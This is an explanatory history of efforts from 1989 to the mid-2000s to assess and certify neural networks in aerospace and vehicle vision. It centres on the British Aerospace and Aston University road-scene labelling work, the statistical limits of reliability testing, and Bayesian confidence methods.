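# Dependability studies of neural networks in aerospace and vehicle vision, 1989 to the mid-2000s

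## Why trained networks were hard to certify in the 1990s

A neural network is a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks for tasks on which nobody can write adequate rules by hand, such as interpreting camera images to find the road ahead of a vehicle or to tell a building from the sky. From about 1989 to the mid-2000s, aerospace firms, carmakers, universities and assessment bodies tried to establish how far anyone could rely on the results.

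An aircraft or a car can carry a component that sometimes makes errors if someone has shown how often it makes them, in what conditions, and how the rest of the system responds. Engineers had established, if imperfect, ways of showing this for ordinary software, but these did not work well for a component whose behaviour was learned from data.

### How a small network labels part of an image

A program that labels the parts of a road scene can work in two stages. The first stage divides the image into regions of similar colour or texture and computes a short list of numbers, called features, for each region, such as its average colour, the roughness of its texture and its height in the frame. In the second stage, the network takes the features of one region and returns a class, such as road, sky or building.

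The commonest type of network in the period was the multilayer perceptron. Most of them have three layers of nodes, as Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, explained in a thesis at Aston University for the assessment body Lloyd's Register. The input nodes hold the features xᵢ. Each hidden node multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a nonlinear function, often an S-shaped curve such as tanh:

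hⱼ = tanh(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

Each output node forms a weighted sum of the hidden values, aₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼhⱼ + cₖ, one for each class. A last step, the softmax function, turns these sums into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σₘ exp(aₘ)

Suppose the sums for a region are 2.0 for road, 0.5 for building and −1.0 for sky. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, so the class probabilities are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039.

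Each hidden unit in a radial basis function network stores a centre, a point in the space of features, and its response falls off with the distance between the input and that centre, for example as exp(−distance²/2s²) for some width s. An input far from everything in the training data leaves all the hidden responses near zero, and Paven noted that the surrounding system can use this as a warning. The hidden units of a multilayer perceptron respond across the whole space, which helps the network to interpolate where examples are sparse. However, it doesn't provide this warning and can return a high probability for an input unlike anything in its training data.

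Developers set the weights of a multilayer perceptron indirectly, through training. They collect regions that people have labelled, start from random weights, and run an optimisation routine that changes the weights step by step to reduce an error function. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which gives each training example an error of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the region above, the error is 0.24 if the correct class is road and 3.24 if it is sky. At the ideal minimum of this function, the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the features, but real training only approaches that ideal. The routine usually settles in a minimum near its starting point, so two runs from different random weights can produce different networks.

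The probabilities matter because some errors are worse than others. In Paven's example of health screening, missing a cancer is worse than diagnosing one falsely. On a road, suppose that labelling an obstacle as road is ten times as harmful as labelling road as an obstacle. Choosing "obstacle" then minimizes expected harm whenever its probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, even if "road" is much more likely. But this works only if obstacles are present in about 9% of the cases to which the network assigns a 9% probability, and training does not guarantee that.

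A low error on the training examples does not prove much. Measurements contain noise, and a network with many weights can fit the noise along with the underlying pattern, which is called overfitting. As training continues, the error on the training examples keeps falling, while the error on new examples falls for a time and then rises. Developers detect overfitting by holding back some labelled examples as a test set. They must not use this set for any design decision, including when to stop training and how many hidden units to use, because its error would then be too low an estimate of the error on new examples.

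### What an assessor expected to find

Dependability covers the properties that justify relying on a system, including reliability and safety. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is formal acceptance by an authority or assessment body that a system meets stated requirements. Lloyd's Register offered both certification and a service it called assurance, which assessed a system against similar criteria but did not lead to a certificate. Paven wrote that if an application failed in conditions for which Lloyd's Register had certified it, the company's credibility would suffer and it could be liable.

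Assessors of conventional safety-related software first looked for a specification, written before the code, of what the program had to do. They then expected to trace each requirement to the code that implemented it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tests had to exercise every branch of the program, so that every instruction had run at least once before the software entered service.

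The first difficulty in certifying a trained network was specifying what it should do. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues) compared two ways of building a model of a marine engine. A conventional team derives equations from the physics and programs them, and could in principle do so without access to an engine. A team using a neural network fits a model to measurements from a real engine. It has no precise functional specification at the start and cannot know in advance how accurate the model will be. Specification is even harder for images. "Label every building as a building" is easy to write, but nobody can restate it as a condition on pixel values, and anyone who could would program that condition directly instead of training a network.

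Individual weights in a trained network could not be traced to requirements. A multilayer perceptron with 10 features, 20 hidden units and 5 classes has 325 weights, including biases, and each class probability depends on all of them. The program that evaluates the network is short, and an assessor can check it by ordinary means, but it is the same program whether the task is road scenes or engine timing. Everything specific to the application is in the weights, which is why Nabney and colleagues compared them to machine code from a compiler.

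Branch testing became trivial because a feed-forward network performs a small, fixed number of arithmetic operations whatever its input, so a single image can execute every instruction. A second image adds no coverage, but the network may get it wrong even if it got the first one right.

Paven concluded that such systems had to be assessed statistically. He did not think this was necessarily a drawback, since safety cases typically state their claims as probabilities of failure. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how small a probability anyone can demonstrate by testing.

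### How far testing can go

Suppose that a component has an unknown but constant probability of failing on any one test, that the tests are independent of one another, and that they are representative of real use. If the failure probability is p, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough tests that a component as bad as p would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

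(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure probability below one in a thousand, this gives 2,995 tests without a failure. A claim ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests. By the same reasoning, a claim of less than one failure per billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years of running. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

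For a camera system, the assumptions behind the required number of tests are at least as hard to satisfy as the number itself. Frames from one afternoon's drive show nearly the same road in the same light, so 2,995 of them amount to far fewer than 2,995 independent tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that one program can show very different reliability in different environments. Each test also needs a known right answer, which for road scenes usually means a person has to label the images.

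Littlewood and Wright pointed out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that safety-critical work commonly requires the removal of all known faults. Software that fails during testing must therefore be repaired. Repairing a network generally means retraining it, which can change every weight, so it is doubtful how much its earlier successes still count as evidence.

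The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets it as the approximate maximum probability, per flight hour, of a catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The limit therefore applies to an effect on the aircraft, which is a narrower meaning than people often give it, and a system can meet it through backups and monitoring as well as through good parts. The FAA added that its method was not directly applicable to software, because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remained in a finished program. It referred developers to a separate software standard, DO-178A, the forerunner of DO-178B, and did not require any program, trained or hand-written, to demonstrate one in a billion by itself.

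Littlewood and Strigini found that exemption hard to defend. They did not think the requirement itself was extravagant, because at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. They argued that if the number came from a genuine risk analysis, it should cover every cause of failure, including design faults. But then nobody could show that a system relying on complex software met it.

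In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they remarked that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

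Butler and Finelli then looked at ways of shortening the test, such as removing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve of this improvement to failure data from six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another approach is to run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, the voted system fails about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same labelled images share an obvious source of error, so this objection probably applies to them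 at least as strongly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same limit with a Bayesian argument. On their model, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failure should put the probability that it survives a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand. A strong prior belief would raise that probability, but the belief needs grounds. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it succeeds in the next, which is only 11/12 after ten successes. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for a thousand, must more or less believe in the million before testing starts.

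In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that the earlier paper set a numerical ceiling on what anyone could claim for software, as readers sometimes thought it did. They said the feasible claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They also granted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides whether each output is correct. For a vision system, the realism of the simulated images would also be in doubt.

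Modest reliability claims are easier to support by testing. About 3,000 independent and representative scenes can support a failure probability of one in a thousand, and a designer can sometimes arrange the system so that a modest figure is enough. British nuclear guidelines of the time, which Littlewood and Strigini cited, never allowed safety-critical software to be assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate and redundant protection.

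Unlike conventional software, a multilayer perceptron also computes a continuous function, so a small enough change in the features can move the class probabilities only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini observed that digital systems in general turn inputs into outputs discontinuously, so good behaviour at one input is no guide to behaviour at nearby inputs. A network's continuity could make it possible to set mathematical limits on its output, but the function may still be steep, and near the boundary between two classes even a slight change in the probabilities can change the label.

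### The projects

If testing alone could not make the safety case, developers needed other evidence as well. In *Guest Editorial*, published in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, Robertson (1997) expected the safety arguments for neural computing to be statistical, and singled out the need to estimate how robust a system would be to inputs outside its training. The main projects approached this in several ways. Most of the dates below are approximate.

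| Date | Organisations | Task of the network | Method of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | British Aerospace | Labelling regions of road scenes | Testing on hand-labelled images |
| Early 1990s | Carnegie Mellon University | Steering a road vehicle from camera images | Rebuilding the input image from the hidden units, as a check on reliability |
| 1995–96 | Aston University, Lloyd's Register | Tracking sleep from brain recordings; setting ignition and fuel injection in engines | Assessment guidelines, with two trial assessments |
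| Late 1990s | Aston University, British Aerospace | Labelling regions of road scenes | Bayesian confidence estimates; error against amount of training data |
| Late 1990s to mid-2000s | NASA, Boeing | Aircraft flight control | Verification and validation of pre-trained and adaptive networks; flight trials |
| About 2000 | DaimlerChrysler | Recognising pedestrians from a car | Counts of missed detections and false alarms |
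| Early 2000s | Goodrich | Measuring fuel in aircraft tanks | Mathematical bounds on the output error |
| Early to mid-2000s | University of York | Safety-critical functions in general | Safety arguments for use in a safety case |

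## The British Aerospace road-scene classifier and its test images

British Aerospace, an aircraft and defence company, had a laboratory called the Sowerby Research Centre at Filton in Bristol. In the late 1980s Andrew Wright, a researcher there, was looking for a way to label the regions of outdoor images. Programs of the time usually gave each region a tentative label based on its brightness and texture, then applied rules about its surroundings to settle the doubtful cases. For example, a region surrounded by sky is unlikely to be a vehicle. Such rules worked on artificial images, but writing a complete and general set for real images was exceptionally hard.

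### From finding roads to labelling whole scenes

In *Image Labelling With A Neural Network*, Wright (1989) trained a multilayer perceptron to learn the effect of context from examples. To limit the computation, he had it decide only whether a region was road. The network had 89 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs. Nine of the inputs described the region itself, with measurements such as its average grey level and compactness. The other 80 described up to eight neighbouring regions, including each one's direction and how much of the border it shared.

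Wright trained the network on about 500 regions, half of them road, from 36 images, which is not many for a network with more than 1,400 weights. On regions held back from training, it recognised 32 of 48 road regions and labelled 9 of 52 other regions as road. On a complete image that was not used in training, it recognised 19 of 23 road regions but also labelled 32 of the other 97 regions as road, so most of the regions it labelled as road were something else. It still did markedly better on this image than a simpler method that compared each region with the most similar training examples. Wright described his results as limited and by no means conclusive.

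Wright also tried to interpret the weights. One combination seemed to pick out the edge of a road, and the weights for the three neighbours with the least shared border were almost zero. Weights can therefore sometimes be partly understood, but he could extract very few such rules, far too few for an assessor to check the network this way.

The University of Bristol already had a group working on vehicles that steer by camera. In *Feature Extraction for Vision Guided Road Vehicles* (1988), Thomas, Dagless and colleagues aimed for speeds of up to 60 km/h on well-defined roads. William Mackeown, a doctoral student at Bristol, extended Wright's approach to more classes and built a database of hand-labelled colour images. In *Contextual Image Labeling with a Neural-Network* (1994), Mackeown and colleagues reported that their network correctly labelled about 72% of the area of unseen images and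 did worse without the features describing a region's neighbours. They used regions with hand-corrected outlines so that mistakes in dividing up the image would not affect the result.

Campbell, Mackeown and colleagues (1995), in *Automatic Interpretation of Outdoor Scenes*, replaced the hand-drawn regions with automatic ones. They compared several ways of dividing up 80 photographs from the database, 40 urban and 40 rural. To score a method, they matched each automatic region with the hand-drawn region it overlapped most, calculated the fraction of the automatic region that lay inside the hand-drawn one, and averaged these fractions, weighted by area. They then did the same for each hand-drawn region against the automatic ones and multiplied the two averages. A perfect division scores 1, while one that cuts the image into single pixels, or leaves it whole, scores close to 0. The best method,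 which sorts pixels into a few groups by grey level, scored 0.589, and the next best scored 0.443.

With four grey-level groups, a network with 29 inputs, 10 hidden units and 11 outputs correctly labelled an average of 81.4% of the area of each unseen image. With the hand-corrected regions, it reached 86.3%. Each image took about a minute to process on a workstation, and a car at 60 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, but Campbell and colleagues thought that a parallel supercomputer could handle five images a second. In 1997 the Bristol group reported labelling 91.1% of image area correctly.

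### The Aston project

These scores did not show how far British Aerospace could rely on such a network inside a larger system. In the second half of the 1990s the company supported the Neural Computing Research Group's *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*, a three-year project at Aston University in Birmingham. The other sponsors were Lloyd's Register, AEA Technology (which grew out of the UK Atomic Energy Authority), and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in Britain. Lloyd's Register's part of the work led to guidelines for assessing neural networks in general. The Aston group named AEA Technology only as a supporter and did not describe any work it did.

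The Neural Computing Research Group listed Francesco Vivarelli and Christopher Williams at Aston, and Wright at the Sowerby Research Centre, for the image part of the project. They used region labelling as a test case for ways of assessing dependability. In the work plan for *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*, the first year was for Bayesian training, which puts error bars on a network's outputs. In the second year, the researchers measured how much each feature mattered and began to measure how performance depended on the amount of training data. They reserved the third year for the theory of generalisation and for reducing the number of features.

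### From photograph to label

British Aerospace gave the Aston group 119 colour images from its Sowerby Image Database. *The Sowerby Image Database* (Collins, Wright and Greenway, 1999) describes the collection as a resource for rigorously developing and testing programs that segment and label images. Photographers took the pictures in and around Bristol (Adams and Williams, 2002, *Dynamic Trees*), using fine-grained 35 mm film under carefully controlled conditions. A calibrated scanner then produced images of 768 by 512 pixels, corrected for the systematic colour errors that scanning introduces.

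The researchers then divided each image into regions using what they called an ideal segmentation, equivalent to drawing a boundary around every object by hand. Mackeown had produced it by running an automatic program, merging neighbouring regions with the same label, and splitting regions that contained more than one object. People assigned each region to one of 11 classes.

A feature program then turned each region into 35 numbers. Nineteen described the region itself: three for its brightness and hue, three for its topology, one for its size, two for its position in the frame, seven for its shape and three for its texture. The other 16 compared it with its four largest neighbours: four for relative brightness, four for relative size and eight for relative position. If a region had fewer than four neighbours, the missing values were set to the average for the neighbours it had. The researchers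 then rescaled every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that features with large units would not dominate at the start of training.

Campbell and colleagues had left out a region's absolute size and position because these depend on the viewpoint. Including them probably helps when the camera always points the same way, since sky is usually high in the frame and road low. But results from one camera position may then not carry over to another.

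Vivarelli and Williams, in *Using Bayesian Neural Networks to Classify Segmented Images* (1997), fed these features into a multilayer perceptron with 30 hidden units. They used 96 images and divided them at random into a training set with 5,832 regions and a test set with 1,505. Dividing whole images, instead of individual regions, meant that no photograph contributed to both sets. The classes in the test set were very uneven:

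| Class | Share of test regions (%) | Share of test area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 6.38 | 11.03 |
| Vegetation | 26.25 | 33.19 |
| Road marking | 1.79 | 0.17 |
| Road surface | 13.02 | 40.40 |
| Road border | 8.04 | 5.57 |
| Building | 24.98 | 5.19 |
| Bounding object (presumably walls and fences) | 6.45 | 2.17 |
| Road sign | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Telegraph pole | 2.79 | 0.23 |
| Shadow | 2.13 | 0.34 |
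| Mobile object | 7.24 | 1.56 |

### Accuracy by region, by image and by area

The best network that Vivarelli and Williams trained correctly labelled 69.0% of the test regions by number and 90.3% by area. The regions it got wrong were mostly small, and a correctly labelled region was on average about four times as large as a wrongly labelled one. Campbell and colleagues had found the same tendency at Bristol. In one of their examples, the network correctly labelled the sky, the road, the houses and most of a car, but it labelled the car's bumper as a road marking and some distant pavement as building.

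Suppose a test set has two images of the same size. The first shows a country road and has four regions: sky (50% of the area), road (30%), a field (19%) and a distant car (1%). The network gets the first three right and labels the car as road, so it is correct on 75% of the regions and 99% of the area. The second image shows a street with no vehicles. It has 16 regions, and the network gets 8 of them right, which cover 70% of the area.

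The network classifies 11 of the 20 regions correctly, or 55%. Averaging the two images' percentages gives 62.5%, because the 4 regions in the first image then count for as much as the 16 in the second. By area, the score is 84.5%. Yet the network mistakes the only vehicle in the test for clear road.

The images were all the same size, so averaging the area scores image by image gives the same result as pooling all the pixels. The Bristol figure of 81.4% is such an average. It could come from a network that classifies about four fifths of every image correctly, or from one that does very well on most images and fails badly on a few. The second network might be much more dangerous in a vehicle, but only the spread of the scores would distinguish the two.

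Campbell and colleagues compared their score of 81.4% with the 9% expected from guessing at random among 11 classes. This baseline is too easy to beat. On the Aston test images, a program that labelled everything as road surface would score 40.4% by area. One that recognised sky, vegetation and road surface perfectly but got everything else wrong, including every building, road sign and vehicle, would score 84.6% by area but only 45.7% by region.

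The area score is also less certain than it looks. Vivarelli and Williams gave a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.3 percentage points for the score by region and 13.6 points for the score by area. The narrower interval matches what you get by treating the 1,505 regions as independent tests. The wider one is about what 18 independent tests would give, and the test set probably contained about 20 images. The wider interval seems more realistic for both scores, since regions from the same photograph share light, camera and place.

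### Conditions outside the test

The ideal segmentation made the task easier than it would be on the road. Mackeown merged neighbouring regions that had the same label, so the outlines depended partly on the labels that the network was supposed to predict. A region's size and shape, both of which were inputs, therefore carried information that a vehicle would not have. In the Bristol experiment, moving from ideal to automatic regions raised the share of the area with the wrong label from 13.7% to 18.6%, or by about a third. The loss for the Aston network could have been larger or smaller, because the Bristol experiment used different images and features.

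Another way to avoid the problem is to do without hand-corrected regions. Feng and Williams (1998), in *Training Bayesian networks for image segmentation*, divided 104 of the Sowerby images into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and trained a network to assign each block to one of seven classes. On 43 test images, the network alone achieved 83.4% accuracy. Combining its outputs with a statistical model of how labels are usually arranged across a scene raised this to 91.6%. They cautioned that this kind of score does not show whether the program has split one object or merged several, or how serious its mistakes are.

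Small and uncommon objects were a harder problem, because a larger network or better segmentation could not make up for a lack of test examples. Only about 14 of the 1,505 Aston test regions were road signs. Even if the network had labelled all 14 correctly, and they were independent and representative, a tester could claim with 95% confidence only that it gets fewer than 19% of road signs wrong. A perfect score on the 109 or so mobile-object regions would support a claim of fewer than 2.7% wrong. In the seven-class version of the database that Adams and Williams used, mobile objects made up 0.5% of the test pixels, so a program that never reported one would lose only half a percentage point of pixel accuracy.

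How much a mistake matters depends on what the labels are for. *Interpreting Image Databases by Region Classification* (Campbell et al., 1997) used a region classifier to search image collections by content, where mislabelling a car makes a search miss a picture or return the wrong one. In a vehicle, mistaking an obstacle for road is much worse than the reverse, but all the percentages above count the two mistakes equally. It would be more useful to a safety assessor to list how often the network gave each possible label for each true class, as Wright did in 1989 for two classes, road and everything else. The assessor could then weight each kind of mistake by its severity and by how often the situation arises in use.

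The photographs covered a narrow range of places and weather. For the 80 Bristol images, the photographers worked only when it was dry and fully overcast, with visibility of at least a kilometre. They used apertures no larger than f/8 to keep near and far objects in focus, and tilted the camera down by about 4 degrees. These controls made programs easier to compare, since changes in the light could not account for differences in their results. But they also excluded low sun, wet roads, fog and darkness. A vehicle still has to find the road in these conditions, which change brightness and texture. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval for dry, overcast days but provide no evidence about the excluded conditions.

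## Bayesian confidence estimates and the amount of training data

A test score such as 69% describes a network's average performance. The vehicle's other systems also need a measure of how reliable each label is. The class probabilities should provide this, but after ordinary training they come from a single set of weights. Another training run can produce a network that fits the same images equally well yet gives very different probabilities for an unusual region.

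Bayesian training accounts for many plausible sets of weights instead of one. Bishop (1995), then at Aston, presented it as a consistent framework for pattern recognition and a potential solution to overfitting.

### Averaging over plausible networks

The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that does not depend on the training data. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes very large weights unlikely. Its standard deviation is 1/√α, where α is a hyperparameter.

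The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the labels in the training data D. To calculate it, one multiplies together the probabilities that the network gives to the correct class of each training region. The negative logarithm of this product is the cross-entropy error that ordinary training minimises. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior distribution, which states how plausible each set of weights is after training:

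p(w | D, α) = p(D | w) p(w | α) / p(D | α)

To classify a new region with features x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

p(class k | x, D, α) = ∫ p(class k | x, w) p(w | D, α) dw

Suppose only two sets of weights, A and B, are possible, both are equally likely at the start, and there are two labelled regions. A gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so its likelihood is 0.72. B gives them 0.6 each, so its likelihood is 0.36. The posterior probabilities are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. For a new region, A gives a 98% probability of road and B gives 30%. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 75%.

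Ordinary training would keep only A and give a 2% chance of an obstacle, whereas the Bayesian average gives 25%. If the vehicle assumes there is an obstacle whenever the probability exceeds the 9% threshold calculated earlier, it would do so only with the Bayesian average.

A real network has too many weights to calculate this average exactly. Titterington (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, reviewed the approximations researchers used instead. The Aston group compared two of them, the evidence framework and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

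### The evidence framework

David MacKay's evidence framework looks for the single most plausible set of weights and then estimates how far the weights could move from it. Training minimises

G(w) = −ln p(D | w) + (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ² + constant

The first term is the cross-entropy error, and the second penalises large weights. G is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum, so the posterior is approximately a Gaussian centred on the best weights. Its covariance is A⁻¹, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of G. The steeper the bowl, the narrower the range of weights that fit the data about equally well.

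The framework also chooses α from the training data, without a separate set of examples. It looks for the α with the highest evidence, p(D | α), which is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

p(D | α) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | α) dw

A very wide prior spends most of its probability on networks that fit badly, and a very narrow one excludes networks that fit well, so the best α lies somewhere in between. The program finds it by repeating the update

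α = γ / Σᵢ wᵢ², with γ = W − α Tr(A⁻¹)

Here W is the number of weights, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and γ is roughly the number of weights that the data determine. After each update, training continues with the new α. Vivarelli and Williams re-estimated α ten times.

With two classes, the effect on a prediction is easy to calculate. Suppose the best weights give log-odds of a in favour of road, and uncertainty about the weights gives a a standard deviation of s. The averaged probability of road is then approximately

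1 / (1 + exp(−a / √(1 + πs²/8)))

If a = 3.89, the best weights alone give a 98% probability of road. Averaging with s = 3 lowers this to 86%, which raises the probability of an obstacle from 2% to 14%. In this approximation, road remains the more likely class however large s becomes. Averaging can therefore change decisions that depend on a threshold, such as a 9% chance of an obstacle, but it doesn't affect a score that counts how often the more likely class is correct.

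The approximation can fail if training stops before it reaches a minimum, because the surface may then curve downwards in some directions, which makes the Gaussian invalid. Vivarelli and Williams set the negative curvatures to zero to avoid this. The matrix A also grows with the square of the number of weights. Their network had 1,421 weights, including biases, so A had about 2 million entries.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

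Radford Neal's MCMC method does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian. It draws a sequence of weight settings, w₁ to w_T, from the posterior and averages their predictions:

p(class k | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(class k | x, wₜ)

Plausible weight settings are hard to find among all the possible ones. Neal's program treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape, where low ground represents plausible weights. It gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. The ball's momentum lets the program move across the landscape faster than it would by making small random changes to the weights. The program also samples α, so the final average accounts for uncertainty about the prior too.

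Vivarelli and Williams used 100 small steps for each push. They ran 200 iterations and discarded the first third to give the sequence time to reach the posterior, which left about 130 weight settings to average. They warned that it is generally very difficult to know when such a simulation has settled. If it has not, it may have missed whole groups of plausible networks, and the resulting confidence estimates will be too high.

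In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal claimed that Bayesian methods let people use complex networks without fear of overfitting. Vivarelli and Williams's work on the British Aerospace images was a practical test of this claim, because they deliberately used a fairly large network to bring out any difference between the two approximations.

### Results on the road scenes

The researchers trained networks with 30 hidden units and also simpler ones with no hidden layer. For each type, they tried using one α for all the weights from the input features and a separate α for each feature. With the full training set of 5,832 regions, the networks labelled the following percentages of the test regions correctly:

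| Network | Separate α for each feature | Evidence framework (%) | MCMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | No | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| No hidden layer | Yes | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| 30 hidden units | No | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| 30 hidden units | Yes | 67.2 | 69.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for each score was about ±2.4 percentage points, and Vivarelli and Williams found no statistically significant differences. MCMC did better in all four comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the networks were tested on the same regions.

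The hidden layer raised the scores by only 1.3 to 2.0 points. An assessor might reasonably give up that much accuracy for the simpler network. It has 396 weights instead of 1,421, and apart from the biases, each weight connects one feature directly to one class.

Vivarelli and Williams then trained the larger network on smaller sets. They divided the training regions into two sets of 2,916, four of 1,458 and eight of 729, and used ten sets each of 365, 182, 91 and 46. The Neural Computing Research Group's *Empirical Learning curves*, a page on the project's website, reported that the two methods performed similarly with large amounts of data and that MCMC seemed better with smaller amounts. It listed significant differences (p < 0.05) at 1,458, 729, 182, 91 and 46 examples.

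The list includes 1,458 examples, but that is only about one example per weight, which is not much data for this network. The number of training sets also matters, because the researchers compared the two methods on each set and used a t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. At 2,916 examples they had only two pairs of results, so the average difference would have had to be 12.7 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with 3.2 times for four pairs and 2.3 times for ten. The test could easily have missed a real difference at 2,916 examples. At 5,832 there was only one training set, so they couldn't use this test.

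The results therefore support an advantage for MCMC when there is at most about one training example per weight. With more data, the experiment cannot distinguish a small advantage from none. The 1997 paper shows the error rates at each size only in a graph, but its text confirms that the evidence framework did worse on small sets. It does not explain why the difference was significant at 182 and 729 examples but not at 365. Chance is a plausible explanation, since the researchers ran several tests on a modest number of training sets.

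Vivarelli and Williams blamed the Gaussian approximation for the poor results on small training sets. With 46 examples and 1,421 weights, the data leave most combinations of weights undetermined, and the posterior is unlikely to resemble a single Gaussian peak. *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning* contains a similar warning that the approximation is questionable, even close to the best weights, when the model is large compared with its training data. MCMC was also faster on small sets, because the evidence framework had to invert the same large matrix regardless of the number of examples.

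Vivarelli and Williams returned to their 1997 comparison in a journal article, *Comparing Bayesian neural network algorithms for classifying segmented outdoor images* (2001). In 1997 they had given both methods the same random starting weights and noted that further runs should check other starting points.

The 1997 experiment also did not test whether the probabilities were right, which matters more to a safety assessor. A tester could check this by collecting all the labels to which the network gave a probability of about 90% and counting how many were correct. Vivarelli and Williams reported only the accuracy of the labels. Averaging over weights can change the probabilities without changing the labels, so equal accuracy does not show that the two methods estimated confidence equally well.

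### Examples per weight

A developer can also use the evidence to choose between networks, by training several, for example with 10, 20 and 30 hidden units, and picking the one with the highest evidence. This would be useful where labelled images are scarce, because the developer does not have to hold back any examples to compare the networks.

In *Bayesian neural networks for classification*, Penny and Roberts (1999) tested the idea on four artificial and four real classification problems. They found it tenable only when there were at least five to ten times as many training examples as weights. But with that many examples, they pointed out, a developer could use cross-validation instead. Cross-validation involves setting aside each part of the data in turn, training on the rest and measuring the error on the part set aside, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the posterior.

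The Aston network had 5,832 examples for 1,421 weights, or 4.1 per weight, which is below the lower limit of five. It would have needed 7,105 examples for a ratio of five and 14,210 for a ratio of ten. With the data available, a network of this design could have had at most 24 hidden units for a ratio of five and 12 for ten. The network with no hidden layer had 14.7 examples per weight, enough for both ratios.

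This means an assessor should not have accepted the evidence as proof that 30 hidden units was the right number. It does not invalidate the Aston results, because Vivarelli and Williams fixed the number in advance and used the evidence only to set the hyperparameters. The true figure was probably worse than 4.1, because regions from the same photograph are not independent examples.

Penny and Roberts were more positive about committees, groups of Bayesian networks that pool their predictions. On the real problems, committees were about as accurate as the best alternative methods and needed very little human intervention.

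### Checking which features matter

A separate α for each feature shows how much the network relies on that feature. If α is 1, the weights leading from the feature have a typical size of about 1. If α is 10,000, their typical size is 0.01, and the feature can hardly affect the result. Training therefore switches off features that do not help. MacKay and Neal called this method automatic relevance determination (ARD). It works with either approximation, and for the larger Aston network it required 38 hyperparameters, one for each of the 35 features and three for the remaining weights and biases.

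ARD made almost no difference to the larger network's accuracy, but it was useful for showing which features the network used. The Neural Computing Research Group's *Automatic Relevance Determination*, another page on the project's website, listed colour, size and position as the most relevant. Of the position features, only the vertical coordinate was this relevant. Vivarelli and Williams found the horizontal coordinate and the features describing a region's topology much less relevant.

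They explained the difference by how people take photographs. The camera is nearly always level, so cars appear within a limited range of heights in the frame but anywhere from left to right. The evidence framework and MCMC gave similar results for most of the features but somewhat different results for those describing a region's shape, for which MCMC's error bars were particularly wide.

An assessor could use ARD to check the training data. Before seeing the results, people who know the task would write down which features should matter and why. If the horizontal coordinate had turned out to be important, for instance, the reason might have been that the photographers always stood on the same side of the road, and that the network had learned this instead of something true of roads in general.

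As expected, the vertical coordinate matters, so a steep hill or hard braking could cause errors by moving the road to an unfamiliar part of the frame. An assessor could ask for tests with the camera tilted, and the safety case could state the range of angles over which the results apply.

Vivarelli and Williams cautioned that a low ARD score does not prove a property irrelevant, because the chosen feature may describe it badly. When two features carry much the same information, ARD may also score one higher more or less arbitrarily. Penny and Roberts found ARD useful for selecting features only in networks with many hidden units, on data with many irrelevant features. A single α covers all classes and conditions, so it cannot show whether a network relies on one feature for road signs and another for cars.

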